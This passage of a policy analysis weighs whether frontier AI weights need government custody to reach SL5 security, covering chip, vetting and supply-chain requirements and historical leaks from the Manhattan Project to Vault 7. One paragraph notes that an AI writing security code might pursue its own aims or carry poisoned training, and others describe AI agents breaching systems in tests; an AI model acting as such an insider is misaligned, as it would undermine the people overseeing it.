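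A company can build a shielded facility with its own money, but it is hard to know whether the facility works, because some of the best attacks and defences are classified. The draft has the company's security chief certify the building, whereas a government would normally send its own inspectors. The task force lists the value of this self-certification as an open question. A company would benefit from inspection and advice by people who know what foreign intelligence services can do.

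The draft calls for AI chips that protect the weights even when an attacker controls the rest of the server. Each chip must prove its identity, deny the server access to its memory, encrypt whatever it sends to other chips and run only approved code. It must also resist physical tampering, because it has to decrypt the weights to use them.

Nvidia's Blackwell chips meet only some of these requirements. Their memory protection relies partly on the server's main processor, and Nvidia doesn't design that protection to withstand physical attacks. An attacker might also extract data by combining approved operations that are each harmless alone.

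An AI company that doesn't design its own chips can't fix these gaps itself. It has to persuade a chipmaker to add the features early, because they take years to develop and nobody can add them to a finished chip. A government could help by being a large customer or by lending experts. One former military security specialist told Harris and Harris that he would not consider an AI chip safe from states unless the NSA or CIA had helped to design it. Taking over the AI company would not by itself change the chips, because another company makes them.

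### Vetting staff without a government's powers

The draft sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary office access to custody of the weights. Every employee fills in a private version of the SF-86, the US government's security clearance questionnaire. At the top two levels, the company also interviews the employee and people who know them. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

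The obligations increase with each level. Employees at the third level must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Those at the fourth must also give notice of travel, and weight custodians must accept restrictions that continue after they leave the job. Only custodians may enter the protected areas unescorted, and two authorised people must always be present.

The main weakness is that the company may use only sources open to a private employer. It can look up court records and call former managers, but it can't search intelligence files to see whether an applicant has met a known foreign agent, or ask an allied government what it knows. Lying to federal investigators on the real SF-86 is also a crime, while an applicant who lies to an employer usually risks only losing the job.

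Privacy law limits the company further. The task force questions how much monitoring is feasible under California's rules on privacy and background checks and Illinois's rules on biometric data. It also has no agreed way to screen foreign citizens or staff in overseas offices to an equivalent standard.

Gaps in vetting matter more than most because hiring is one of the routes that RAND's experts thought a top-priority operation could probably exploit. Ordinary checks may reveal debts, a criminal record or an invented degree, but they are much less likely to reveal an agent whose clean history a foreign service has spent years preparing.

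To limit what any one agent could do, the draft requires two people, at least one of them a custodian, to approve sensitive operations on the weights. This is a strong defence against a single agent but a weaker one against two. Suppose a company has 20 custodians and sends one randomly chosen pair into the enclave each day. If two of the 20 are agents, they are more likely than not to go in together within about four and a half months, and it could happen sooner if they had any influence over the schedule. The two-person rule therefore works only if vetting keeps the number of agents very low.

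The task force says its scheme comes as close to government clearances as a private company can manage, but it leaves open whether that is good enough. It suggests three ways a government could help. A classified contract would make the company a government contractor, so officials could investigate its staff for clearances. An information-sharing arrangement would let an agency warn the company about an applicant or employee. Congress could also pass a law creating new vetting powers for AI companies.

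Vetting is the clearest case in which a company lacks legal power as well as money or technology. All three remedies could leave the company in private hands, though officials who decide who may work on a model have real control over it. Vetting might also be slow. In the talk *Security*, the task force's co-leader, Thiergart (2025), argued that American clearances take too long for AI companies, where many technical staff aren't citizens.

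### Suppliers and buildings that a new owner would inherit

For hardware, the draft requires the company to keep an inventory of suppliers, to apply security terms to their subcontractors and, where possible, to buy important parts from more than one source. It also requires the company to physically inspect critical components, with techniques such as X-rays and electrical tests. A company can do this alone if it spends enough. With a government contract, it might also be able to buy some chips through the Trusted Foundry programme, a network of vetted manufacturers that is otherwise closed to private companies.

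Inspection has limits when a rival state's industry makes the parts. Harris and Harris interviewed more than a hundred specialists, including former intelligence officers and special forces operators. They found that most American substations contain Chinese components that could serve as back doors for sabotage, and data centres get their power through substations. Many servers also depend on a management chip that monitors temperature and power and keeps running when the server is off. ASPEED, a Taiwanese company, makes about 70 per cent of these chips. Harris and Harris expect China to target the company, because anyone who controls the management chip has privileged access to the server.

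Taiwan's TSMC also makes most AI chips. By 2025 it could have made many of them in Arizona, but nearly all its capacity for packaging, the step that joins a chip to its memory, was in Taiwan. A former intelligence official told Harris and Harris that the only guaranteed defence is to control every step from mining minerals to installing the finished part. The pair estimated that moving the critical supply chains to the United States or its allies would take years.

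The buildings are vulnerable too. In November 2024, Harris and Harris toured an AI data centre with a team that included former special forces operators. The team identified an attack that could disable the $2 billion site for no more than $30,000. The site's security chief thought repairs would take at least six months. Harris and Harris withheld the method but noted that simple additions would block the cheapest versions of the attack.

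These requirements are the same whoever owns the AI company, because a government that nationalised one would inherit the same servers, substations and Taiwanese chips. Harris and Harris want Washington to begin preparing secure facilities at once, but they also warn that a national project built from existing parts could contain Chinese back doors from the start.

Hidden components are a greater danger to the building than to the weights. A component that steals data has to send the data out, which an air gap, shielding and a bandwidth limit all make harder, provided the equipment that enforces the limit is sound. A component designed to wreck a power supply doesn't need to send anything out, so SL5 measures against theft would leave a project exposed to a rival that would settle for stopping the project's work.

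One former operative who spoke to Harris and Harris thought a government could build an SL5 facility for AI, but knew of no ultra-secure project of that size. This weakens premise 3. Governments have secure rooms, staff with security clearances and knowledge of foreign methods, but they don't have a finished SL5 facility ready to hold a frontier model.

An expert who works with AI companies told Harris and Harris that reaching even SL4 would take at least a year and a half to two years, with massive investment. SL5 would almost certainly need new data centres, because builders can't add adequate shielding to existing ones.

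### How well the leading companies are protected

No leading company is publicly known to have reached SL5, and outside estimates put most of them well below it. In May 2025, Thiergart judged that most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought the most advanced might have begun some SL4 work, and that some others were much further behind. In 2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the frontier companies at roughly SL3, which is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders but not states. Rosen and Covino were more pessimistic, writing that most of these companies remained vulnerable to highly capable criminals as well.

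All three are informed opinions rather than published audits, because companies keep the details of their defences secret. But they agree on the point that matters for premise 2. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* adds that, on present trends, SL5 will probably not arrive before AI can automate AI research.

The companies' commitments don't include closing the gap. In 2025, Google DeepMind's safety framework recommended protection only up to about SL4, even for models that could do AI research with almost no human involvement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was firmer in principle, restating a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards, including security, kept the risk acceptably low.

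Anthropic changed its approach in February 2026 with the third version of its policy, which it presented as an update that would make its decisions more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026). According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic now argued that a company that slowed down alone would fall behind, and that less responsible rivals might take the lead.

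The new policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry and relies more on disclosure. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force from July, keeps a section on external review. Such reviews may show how large the security gap is, but they don't oblige the company to close it by a particular date.

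The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as Anthropic, had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. Its expert panel gave no company more than a B- for its safety framework, and criticized some frameworks for lacking measurable thresholds, independent audits or clear rules about who decides. The grades cover many risks besides theft, so they are weak evidence of how hard it would be to steal a particular model, but better evidence that outsiders can't rely on the companies' promises.

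*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues that real assurance would require SL5, but that even a safety-minded company shouldn't adopt it alone, partly because less careful rivals would then rush ahead. If that is right, companies fall short of SL5 partly because of competition, and a rule binding all of them would remove some of that obstacle.

Premise 2 is therefore well supported for now, but its stronger form, that private companies could never reach SL5, is not. A company could build or buy most of what the draft requires if it had years to prepare and accepted slower research. The exceptions are vetting, certain restricted equipment and classified knowledge of how states attack.

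### AI that finds software flaws

RAND designed its scales in 2024, when finding unknown flaws in well-protected software took rare skill. To illustrate how people estimate the cost of an attack, it gave a figure of $500,000 for buying or developing a way to take over a computer through the Chrome browser. Two years later, Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of unknown flaws across almost every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks without human guidance. The Future of Life Institute reports that some runs cost less than $50. That figure excludes the runs that found nothing, so it isn't directly comparable to RAND's, but the cost has clearly fallen a lot.

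Weaker attackers may gain the most from AI that can find software flaws. RAND required four independent layers at SL4 because it expected states to have large stocks of unknown flaws. A criminal group with a capable enough model could now build its own stock, so SL3 may no longer protect a company even from the attackers it is meant to stop. A leading state already had such flaws, but it could use AI to search a company's own specialised software, which few outsiders have studied.

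An AI company can also use the same models to search its code for flaws before an attacker does, and it has the source code and the authority to fix them. RAND's SL5 calls for a dedicated team of top experts to look for unknown flaws, and AI could make that work much cheaper.

After finding a flaw, the company still has to write or obtain a repair, check that it breaks nothing and install it everywhere. It also depends on suppliers for much of its software. Even RAND's SL3 allows seven days to install critical updates on production systems. Rosen and Covino expect defenders to adapt more slowly than attackers unless governments help them.

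The draft standard's design suits these conditions. An enclave that runs very little software has fewer flaws to find, and a bandwidth limit built into hardware holds no matter how many software flaws an attacker knows. The draft also treats the AI as a possible insider threat. A model that writes or checks security code could let an attacker in if someone had corrupted its training data or if it pursued its own aims. The first version contains no measures specifically against a model with its own aims, although many of the defences against spies would also restrain such a model.

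Better software does little to stop bribery, extortion or an agent who gets a job at the company. RAND's experts estimated that a top-priority operation using any one of these methods would have more than an 80 per cent chance of success against a company with basic defences. If AI makes software much harder to break into, foreign intelligence services will have more reason to recruit company employees, which is the threat private companies have the fewest powers to counter.

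## How well governments and companies have kept comparable secrets

Premise 3, that a government can supply the protection companies lack, depends partly on how well governments guard their own secrets. Nobody is known to have guarded a frontier model at SL5, so the best evidence comes from other easily copied secrets that rival states wanted, such as bomb designs, personal files and hacking tools. Hacking tools are the closest parallel to model weights because a thief can use a copy immediately.

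### The atomic spies

An Army report of December 1945 described the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, as "more drastically guarded than any other highly secret war development", according to the New York Times' *Espionage Threatened the Manhattan Project, Declassified Report Says* (2014). The Federation of American Scientists quotes an official account of one project agent who worked as a hotel clerk for more than two years to observe suspects.

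The Manhattan Project's security efforts caught some spies. According to OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, a history written for the US Department of Energy, officials learned in 1943 that Soviet agents were approaching physicists at Berkeley. They put the scientists under surveillance and had some drafted into the army to keep them away from sensitive work. In 1944 they dismissed suspected informants in Berkeley and Chicago.

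Manhattan Project security officers missed the most important spies. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team, had offered his services to Soviet intelligence in late 1941 and later passed on detailed weapon designs from Los Alamos, the laboratory that developed the bomb. Theodore Hall, another physicist there, supplied material that confirmed and added to what Fuchs had sent. David Greenglass, an army machinist, sent information through his wife to his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. All three worked at Los Alamos at the same time, and none knew that the others were spying. Most of the atomic spies, including these three, acted out of political conviction, and most approached the Soviets themselves.

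American codebreakers exposed Fuchs and Greenglass years later by decrypting old Soviet cables. The cables also pointed to Hall, but the government had too little other evidence to prosecute him, according to OSTI.

The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was almost identical to the one the Americans had tested four years earlier. OSTI, citing the historian David Holloway, estimates that spying saved the Soviet Union at least 12 to 18 months, and FAS mentions estimates of about two years. The saving was limited because the Soviet Union still had to obtain uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium. A stolen bomb design is therefore more like a stolen algorithmic insight, which the thief still has to use to train a model, than like stolen weights, which are already a trained model.

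The Manhattan Project kept its work secret from Germany and Japan, but not from the Soviet Union. Unlike Germany and Japan, the Soviet Union had many sympathisers in America and Britain, and the US Office of Scientific and Technical Information (OSTI) thinks it very unlikely that anyone could have kept its spies out.

### Personnel files and intelligence documents

In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management, which kept records on federal employees, discovered that intruders had copied background investigation data on about 21.5 million people. American officials blamed China. The data came from forms such as the SF-86, the security clearance questionnaire that the draft SL5 standard adapts for AI companies. Applicants list their relatives, foreign contacts, debts and past drug use on it. The intruders also took 5.6 million people's fingerprints. A foreign intelligence service could use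 these records to choose people to recruit or blackmail, or to recognise American officers working under false names.

In 2014, intruders used a login stolen from a contractor to enter the network of the US Office of Personnel Management. The agency was preparing to expel another group it had already found there, and did not notice the new one. The new group copied the background investigation files that summer, and the agency found out in April 2015.

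The network was unclassified and badly defended, so the theft provides little evidence of how well a state protects its most important secrets. But it weakens the case for government vetting, because the stolen records were produced by that vetting. If the government investigated AI researchers for clearances, it would have to guard similar files on them. A company with its own version of the questionnaire would have the same problem on a smaller scale.

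Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor who had passed the government's vetting, copied files from classified networks. His work on the agency's computer systems gave him unusually wide access, and American investigators estimated that he took about 1.5 million documents. The NSA discovered the scale of the loss only after newspapers began publishing some of the documents in June 2013, about a year after he began copying them.

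Snowden's documents revealed how the NSA collected intelligence, but a rival that read them still had to build its own tools. The next major leak contained the NSA's tools, and officials broadly agreed that it did far more damage to American intelligence than Snowden's did, according to the Star-Advertiser's *Security breach, spilled secrets have shaken NSA to its core*.

### The NSA's stolen hacking tools

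In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published some of the NSA's hacking tools and tried to auction more. The tools exploited flaws in products from companies such as Cisco and Fortinet. Until the manufacturer releases a patch for such a flaw and customers install it, anyone with a copy of the tool can use it, even if they could not have written it themselves.

Nobody has publicly established how the tools got out. Reuters (2016) reported that investigators were focusing on the theory that an NSA operative had carelessly left the tools on a remote computer, where Russian hackers found them. Schneier (2017), in *Who Are the Shadow Brokers?*, argued that someone had obtained the material years before publishing it. He thought that only a state could have done so, and that Russia was the most likely candidate.

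The Star-Advertiser reported that fifteen months into the investigation, officials still didn't know whether the cause was a hack, an insider or both. The government had arrested three NSA employees since 2015 for taking classified files. A contractor, Harold Martin, had also taken home an estimated 50 terabytes of data over about two decades, though prosecutors never charged him with giving anything to the Shadow Brokers. Journalists were still describing the case as unsolved in May 2026, according to the news aggregator ThreatCluster.

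The most harmful release, in April 2017, included EternalBlue, a tool for taking over Windows computers through a flaw in the way they share files. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, and some people suspected that the NSA had warned the company, according to the encyclopedia article *The Shadow Brokers*. Many owners had not installed the fix. By 25 April, attackers had used the leaked tools to install a back door on more than 200,000 machines, according to a log kept by the security firm mnemonic (2017).

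On 12 May, a program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread between computers, locking files and displaying ransom notes. It disrupted hospitals across England. NotPetya followed on 27 June, permanently disabling computers at companies around the world. The White House estimated NotPetya's damage at $10 billion. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya.

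Schneier had thought North Korea probably couldn't steal the tools from the NSA, but it could use them anyway because somebody else had published them. A stolen model could spread the same way, so more states may end up with the weights than could steal them.

People who obtained the leaked NSA tools could also improve them. De Tomas Colatin's *The Shadow Brokers publishing the NSA vulnerabilities (2016)* describes how users modified one to work against newer Cisco software. Someone who steals a model can likewise train it further for new tasks.

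Losing a model is worse than losing a hacking tool in one respect, because no fix can make a stolen model useless. Microsoft could weaken EternalBlue by patching Windows. Defenders can also patch particular flaws that a stolen model might be used to exploit, but whoever has the model can still use it to find other flaws or do different work.

Model weights are easier to protect than most hacking tools in two ways. They are much larger, so a slow connection can protect them. An agency can also use a model remotely and receive only its answers, while a hacking tool often has to run on someone else's computer, where the owner or another spy may find it. The agency would lose the second advantage if it copied the weights to many bases or put them in equipment it sends into the field.

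### The CIA's own explanation of Vault 7

In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing a collection of CIA hacking tools that it called Vault 7. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) called the theft the largest data loss in the agency's history and concluded that an employee had stolen the files in spring 2016. In 2022 a jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, of the theft.

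The tools were on a software development network separate from the CIA's main one. The network was certified and met every security requirement in force at the time. Yet the agency had no system for monitoring what users did on it. Staff shared administrator passwords, and the agency had no effective controls on copying files to portable drives. Most of the sensitive tools were open to people who didn't need them, and users could access old data indefinitely. Prosecutors said Schulte took backup copies.

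The review blamed these failings on priorities and divided responsibility more than on missing technology. The unit had concentrated on building cyber weapons and neglected to protect them. Teams ran such networks outside the control of the agency's main computer department so they could move faster, and no single officer had the power to make every system secure. The CIA had also been slow to adopt safeguards it knew it needed after breaches at other agencies. A frontier AI project under pressure to beat a rival would also be tempted to put speed ahead of security, whether a company or a government ran it.

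Because of the missing records, the CIA could only estimate that the employee had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The difference is equal to nearly seventeen copies of a two-terabyte model.

The finished versions of the tools were in a better-protected folder called Gold, which contained several terabytes. The CIA judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks didn't have the folder, partly because its size made it harder to take out, and partly because WikiLeaks had published older material when Gold contained newer and more usable versions. This evidence is indirect, and WikiLeaks claimed to hold much more than it had released. But it supports the idea behind the SL4 and SL5 limits on data transfer, that a large file with its own protection can stay safe even when other data on the same network is stolen.

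The review is nine years old, and American agencies may have improved since, but a more recent test is discouraging. In June 2026, a US official told the Associated Press that one of Anthropic's Mythos models had found weaknesses in classified government systems (*Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026). Senator Mark Warner said the model had broken into almost all of them within hours. He attributed this claim to the head of the NSA, and the agency declined to comment. Neither statement establishes how much access the model had at the start, which matters a great deal because outsiders can't normally reach classified networks.

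### What companies have lost

Companies have also lost secrets to their own employees. In May 2022 Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. He pasted the material into a note-taking app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. He took methods and designs rather than a finished model. Google discovered the copying in December 2023. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding, who had been setting up an AI company in China, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

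Microsoft lost a secret more like model weights. In 2023 Chinese hackers used a stolen signing key, a short piece of secret data, to pose as legitimate users of its email service. They read the mail of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The State Department noticed the break-in by examining its own email records. The key dated from 2016, and Microsoft should have retired it years earlier. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and still didn't know how the hackers had obtained the key.

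Later that year, Russian intelligence entered Microsoft through an old test account that lacked two-factor authentication. The hackers read senior executives' email, then used information from it to reach some of the company's source code. Microsoft is one of the world's largest suppliers of security software, so these cases suggest that money and expertise may not be enough to protect secrets.

OpenAI staff found a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room on 30 September 2026, and the FBI arrested an engineer nine days later. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that security cameras had recorded the engineer near the room about six times, although he wasn't authorised to use it. OpenAI saw no sign that he had improperly taken weights, source code or customer data.

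The engineer pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording conversations, and his trial will begin on 20 January 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). Prosecutors have said he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family but have not charged him with espionage. His lawyer wrote that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he stole trade secrets or worked for Saudi Arabia (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room*). Prosecutors replied that the investigation was not over. Until the trial, the case shows only that someone could hide a recorder where executives met. Such a device could capture plans and methods, but not weights.

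In October 2026 Cathedral, a new security company, reported that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours during a friendly test. The agents entered through third-party software for sales, personnel and administration, and reached salary details, meeting transcripts and staff messages about advanced models (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*).

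Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but said it had not exposed weights or source code. It also said Cathedral had spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before trying products from Anthropic's suppliers (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). The two companies disagree about how important the findings are and whether Cathedral followed the testing rules. Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed Cathedral's report for the Washington Post, thought the problem was serious and said Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026, *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统*).

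Anthropic's separation of its business systems from its model weights may have worked. But neither company has published evidence that anyone made a determined attempt to cross it, and a top-priority state operation would have more than a few days to try.

### How long the thefts went unnoticed

The holders of these secrets took anything from days to years to notice, and several learned of the theft from somebody else.

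| Case | Theft or spying began | Discovery | Delay | How the holder found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchs | Late 1941 | 1949–50 | About 8 years | American codebreakers read old Soviet cables |
| Personnel files | Summer 2014 | April 2015 | About 9 months | The agency's own security checks |
| Snowden | Mid-2012 | June 2013 | About a year | Newspapers published documents |
| NSA tools | Unknown | Publicly known in August 2016 | Unknown, possibly years | Not publicly established |
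| CIA tools | Spring 2016 | March 2017 | About a year | WikiLeaks announced that it had them |
| Google files | May 2022 | December 2023 | About 19 months | Google noticed a later upload and checked past activity |
| Microsoft key | Email access from May 2023; theft of key earlier | June 2023 | About a month for the email; unknown for the key | The State Department told Microsoft |
| Microsoft executives' email | Late November 2023 | January 2024 | About 7 weeks | Microsoft's security team |
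| OpenAI recorder | Late September 2026 | 30 September 2026 | Days | OpenAI found the device |
| Cathedral's test | October 2026 | October 2026 | Access cut on the day of detection | Anthropic's monitoring, and Cathedral's report |

The company delays are generally shorter, but this is weak evidence that companies are better at detection. Most of their cases are more recent, and monitoring has improved. An intruder in an email system also leaves different traces from an employee who walks out with a drive. The Cathedral case was a test, and the people who ran it intended to report it.

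Discovering the theft of a frontier model even a year later would be very late, because the thief could have used up a seven-month lead by then. Early detection would give defenders time to fix weaknesses the model might exploit, and let the victim close the route the thief had used before the thief returned for the next model.

### Why no failure rate can be computed

Counting these cases would not show whether governments or companies keep secrets better, because nobody knows how many serious attempts were made against each or how many succeeded.

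A successful theft can go undetected. The CIA conceded in its review that if a state had taken the Vault 7 files and kept quiet, the agency might still not have known. Even a theft that the victim discovers may be kept from the public. According to *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, the public can read part of the CIA review only because prosecutors used it as evidence in court and Wyden then obtained it. Historians didn't confirm a fourth wartime spy at Los Alamos, Oscar Seborer, until 2019, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The fourth atomic spy* (2021). Companies also have reasons to keep thefts secret, including protecting their customers' trust and their share price.

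Successes are even harder to count, because a secret that nobody steals produces no scandal and often no document that outsiders can read. Even when historians know about a secret, they may struggle to show that protection worked. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, found almost nothing published on whether wartime secrecy had kept the Germans ignorant. He pointed out that Germany's failure to build a bomb is not strong evidence that secrecy worked, because the Germans might have had information and disbelieved it or failed to share it.

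Governments also attract stronger attackers than most companies do, so a government can have a worse record than a company even if it protects its secrets better. The table shows an invented example in which a government is half as likely as a company to lose a secret to either kind of attack.

| | Top-priority attempts that succeed | Standard attempts that succeed | Total thefts in 100 attempts |
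|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 20 of 50 (40%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 25 |
| Company | 4 of 5 (80%) | 19 of 95 (20%) | 23 |

The government has the higher overall loss rate because half of its attackers are the most dangerous kind. Moving the company's secrets to the government would reduce thefts if the attackers stayed the same, but it could increase thefts if the move attracted more top-priority attempts.

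The known cases therefore can't show that government custody is worse. But they do rule out a strong version of premise 3, which holds that the state already has a reliable way to protect secrets and only needs to extend it to AI. The NSA and CIA both lost control of their own hacking tools, even though they had vetted the staff guarding them.

### Insiders and unnecessary copies

Fuchs, Snowden, Schulte and Ding all had permission to enter the places where they worked, and Snowden and Schulte also had security clearances. This limits what AI companies can expect from the government's vetting powers. Investigators can hardly predict that someone will later become angry or decide that a principle matters more than the rules. But nobody knows how many spies the same vetting turned away.

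Restricting what insiders can take may be more dependable than vetting them. The employee who took much of the material around the CIA's better-protected folder seems not to have taken the folder itself. A two-person rule would also have made the thefts by Snowden and Schulte harder, since both are believed to have acted alone. It would have done less to stop Fuchs, who learned weapon designs as part of his job and could remember them.

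In several cases thieves used a copy or an account that the organisation no longer needed. Microsoft had kept an old signing key and an old test account, and the CIA had left backups within an insider's reach. If Reuters' sources were right, the NSA lost its tools because an operative left them on a computer where they did not belong. AI companies also accumulate extra copies of their weights. Training software saves the weights at intervals so that training can resume after a failure, and researchers make smaller or modified versions for experiments. A government would not protect these copies by taking custody of the main file.

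### Whether state custody buys time

A defence that eventually fails can still be worth having, especially for a secret that loses value quickly. Suppose a model is worth stealing for seven months and a thief has a 10 per cent chance of success each month. The model has about a 48 per cent chance of staying secure for that period. Halving the monthly risk raises that to about 70 per cent, even though the defence would probably still fail over several years.

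There is little historical evidence that state custody alone keeps a secret from rivals for long. Soviet intelligence learned of Anglo-American plans for a bomb in September 1941, almost a year before the US Army set up the organisation that ran the Manhattan Project, and soon had sources inside the project. After that, the main obstacle for the Soviet Union was producing a bomb, and a state that stole weights and already had enough chips would face no comparable delay. The NSA kept its hacking tools secret for some time before losing them, but nobody has publicly established when they were stolen, so the length of that delay is unknown.

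The best evidence that protection can delay a thief comes from the CIA, where the same employee apparently got the loosely guarded files but not the better-guarded ones, so the difference lay in how the agency protected each set. A company could also have installed most of the missing safeguards, such as activity logs, individual passwords and control of portable drives.

Governments have a clearer advantage in finding out what foreign spies have already done. American codebreakers helped to identify Fuchs after he had returned to Britain to work on its atomic programme, and the State Department alerted Microsoft to the Chinese intrusion. The American government did not control either of the organisations it warned.

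## Whether government help is enough or government control is needed

According to Premise 4, government help that leaves a company in charge, such as the State Department's warning to Microsoft, would not be enough to protect a frontier model, so a government would have to take control.

Companies can't obtain three parts of SL5 alone: deep vetting, some restricted equipment and classified knowledge of how states attack. A government can supply all three to a private company. Premise 4 therefore depends largely on whether companies would accept the help, pay for everything else and put up with slower research.

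### Aschenbrenner's case for a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that AI companies would not adopt strict security on their own. In *Situational Awareness* he called security a tragedy of the commons, in which each company acts sensibly for itself and all of them end up worse off. If strict security slows research by 10 per cent, a company that adopts it alone falls behind its competitors. But the United States would gain if every company adopted it, because American research at 90 per cent of its old speed would still be ahead, and there would be no lead if China stole the research immediately.

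Aschenbrenner thought companies could resist ordinary industrial espionage if they tried. He pointed to trading firms that keep their methods secret even though an employee could reveal the most valuable ones in an hour's conversation. But he expected China to eventually make AI its top intelligence priority. He argued that only a government could then vet staff intensively, threaten leakers with prison, guard data centres like military bases and draw on the NSA's knowledge of state attacks. In a later chapter, *IV. The Project*, he concluded that "security alone is sufficient to necessitate the government project".

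His reasons don't fully support that conclusion. In the same chapter he wrote that resisting an all-out Chinese effort would take "extensive cooperation" from American intelligence agencies, and a company can cooperate with an agency that doesn't control it. The government can also apply the powers he listed to private companies. Linwei Ding, for example, was convicted of stealing from Google, which no agency runs. Private companies operate most American nuclear power plants, and federal rules require them to employ armed guards. The government vets defence contractors' staff, and the NSA could test a company's defences without managing the company.

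The project Aschenbrenner predicted would centralise AI development under government control, but the government would not necessarily own it. He thought it might resemble the Defense Department's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or a joint venture between the government, AI companies and the cloud companies that rent out computing power. Researchers might never become government employees, but he expected the leading companies to merge, more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. Besides preventing theft, his reasons for the project included winning the race with China and keeping company executives from commanding a decisive weapon.

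### An anonymous estimate

Aschenbrenner also reported that an unnamed security expert thought China would probably succeed in stealing the weights if it made this its top priority, even against an all-out private security effort. The expert thought only something like a government project could bring the chance of theft below 10%.

This estimate is weak evidence. Readers don't know who the expert is, what experience the figure is based on or whether the expert stood to gain from a government project. Aschenbrenner's phrase, "more or less, a government project", could mean anything from a private site that the NSA tests to a complete government takeover.

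He also didn't say what period the estimate covered. A 9 per cent chance of theft over a model's whole useful life would be an excellent result, but a 9 per cent chance every month would mean about a 48 per cent chance over seven months. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation, so a different expert might have given Aschenbrenner a very different number.

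### The forecast and events up to December 2026

Aschenbrenner expected some form of government project to be under way between late 2026 and 2028. Officials have become more interested. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025 (Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Fortune (2026) reported that Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, warned other executives that month that people who wanted to nationalise AI companies had the momentum.

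But the leading companies haven't merged, and nobody has announced a secure government site for their researchers. Anthropic moved in the opposite direction on 19 November, when it began trading on the stock market after raising $81 billion from investors (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said it might be better for a government project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things people can. He added that this didn't seem "super likely on the current trajectory", Futurism reported.

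So Aschenbrenner has been right about the direction so far, and his forecast has two years left. Even if it comes true, that won't show that security required government control, because governments also take control for other reasons. R Street's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* reports that Trump administration officials held preliminary talks with AI companies in 2026 about acquiring shares or sharing profits.

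Aschenbrenner also forecast that American companies would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, and nobody outside the intelligence services can tell whether he was right. Harris and Harris wrote in 2025 that China had "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier company. Aschenbrenner had thought the discovery of such spying might finally push Washington to act, but their report didn't have that effect.

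### Help that leaves companies in charge

Sella Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* is the most detailed plan for government help. Nevo, a RAND researcher who worked on the 2024 study of model weights, wants the US government to spend two to three years developing the means to protect AI systems at SL5. Companies or agencies could then adopt them quickly if a model needed them. Until then, the programme wouldn't slow anyone's research.

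The plan divides the work among agencies that already do something similar. The NSA and CISA would share their techniques for auditing software. The Commerce Department would trace where every important component comes from. CISA would work with the Pentagon's vetting agency on a screening process for AI staff, which might need changes to employment law. Nevo cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules as a precedent. Intelligence agencies would collect information on plots against AI companies and speed up clearances for key employees so those employees could read it.

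Every three months, the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command would test important AI systems by attacking them, using unknown software flaws, break-ins, deception and the login details of a simulated rogue employee. In a 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish, formerly of Anthropic's security team, explained that a company can't know it has reached SL5 until an attacker as capable as a leading state has tried to get in. Hired testers are less skilled than state hackers, and they can't legally place spies in a company or break into its suppliers.

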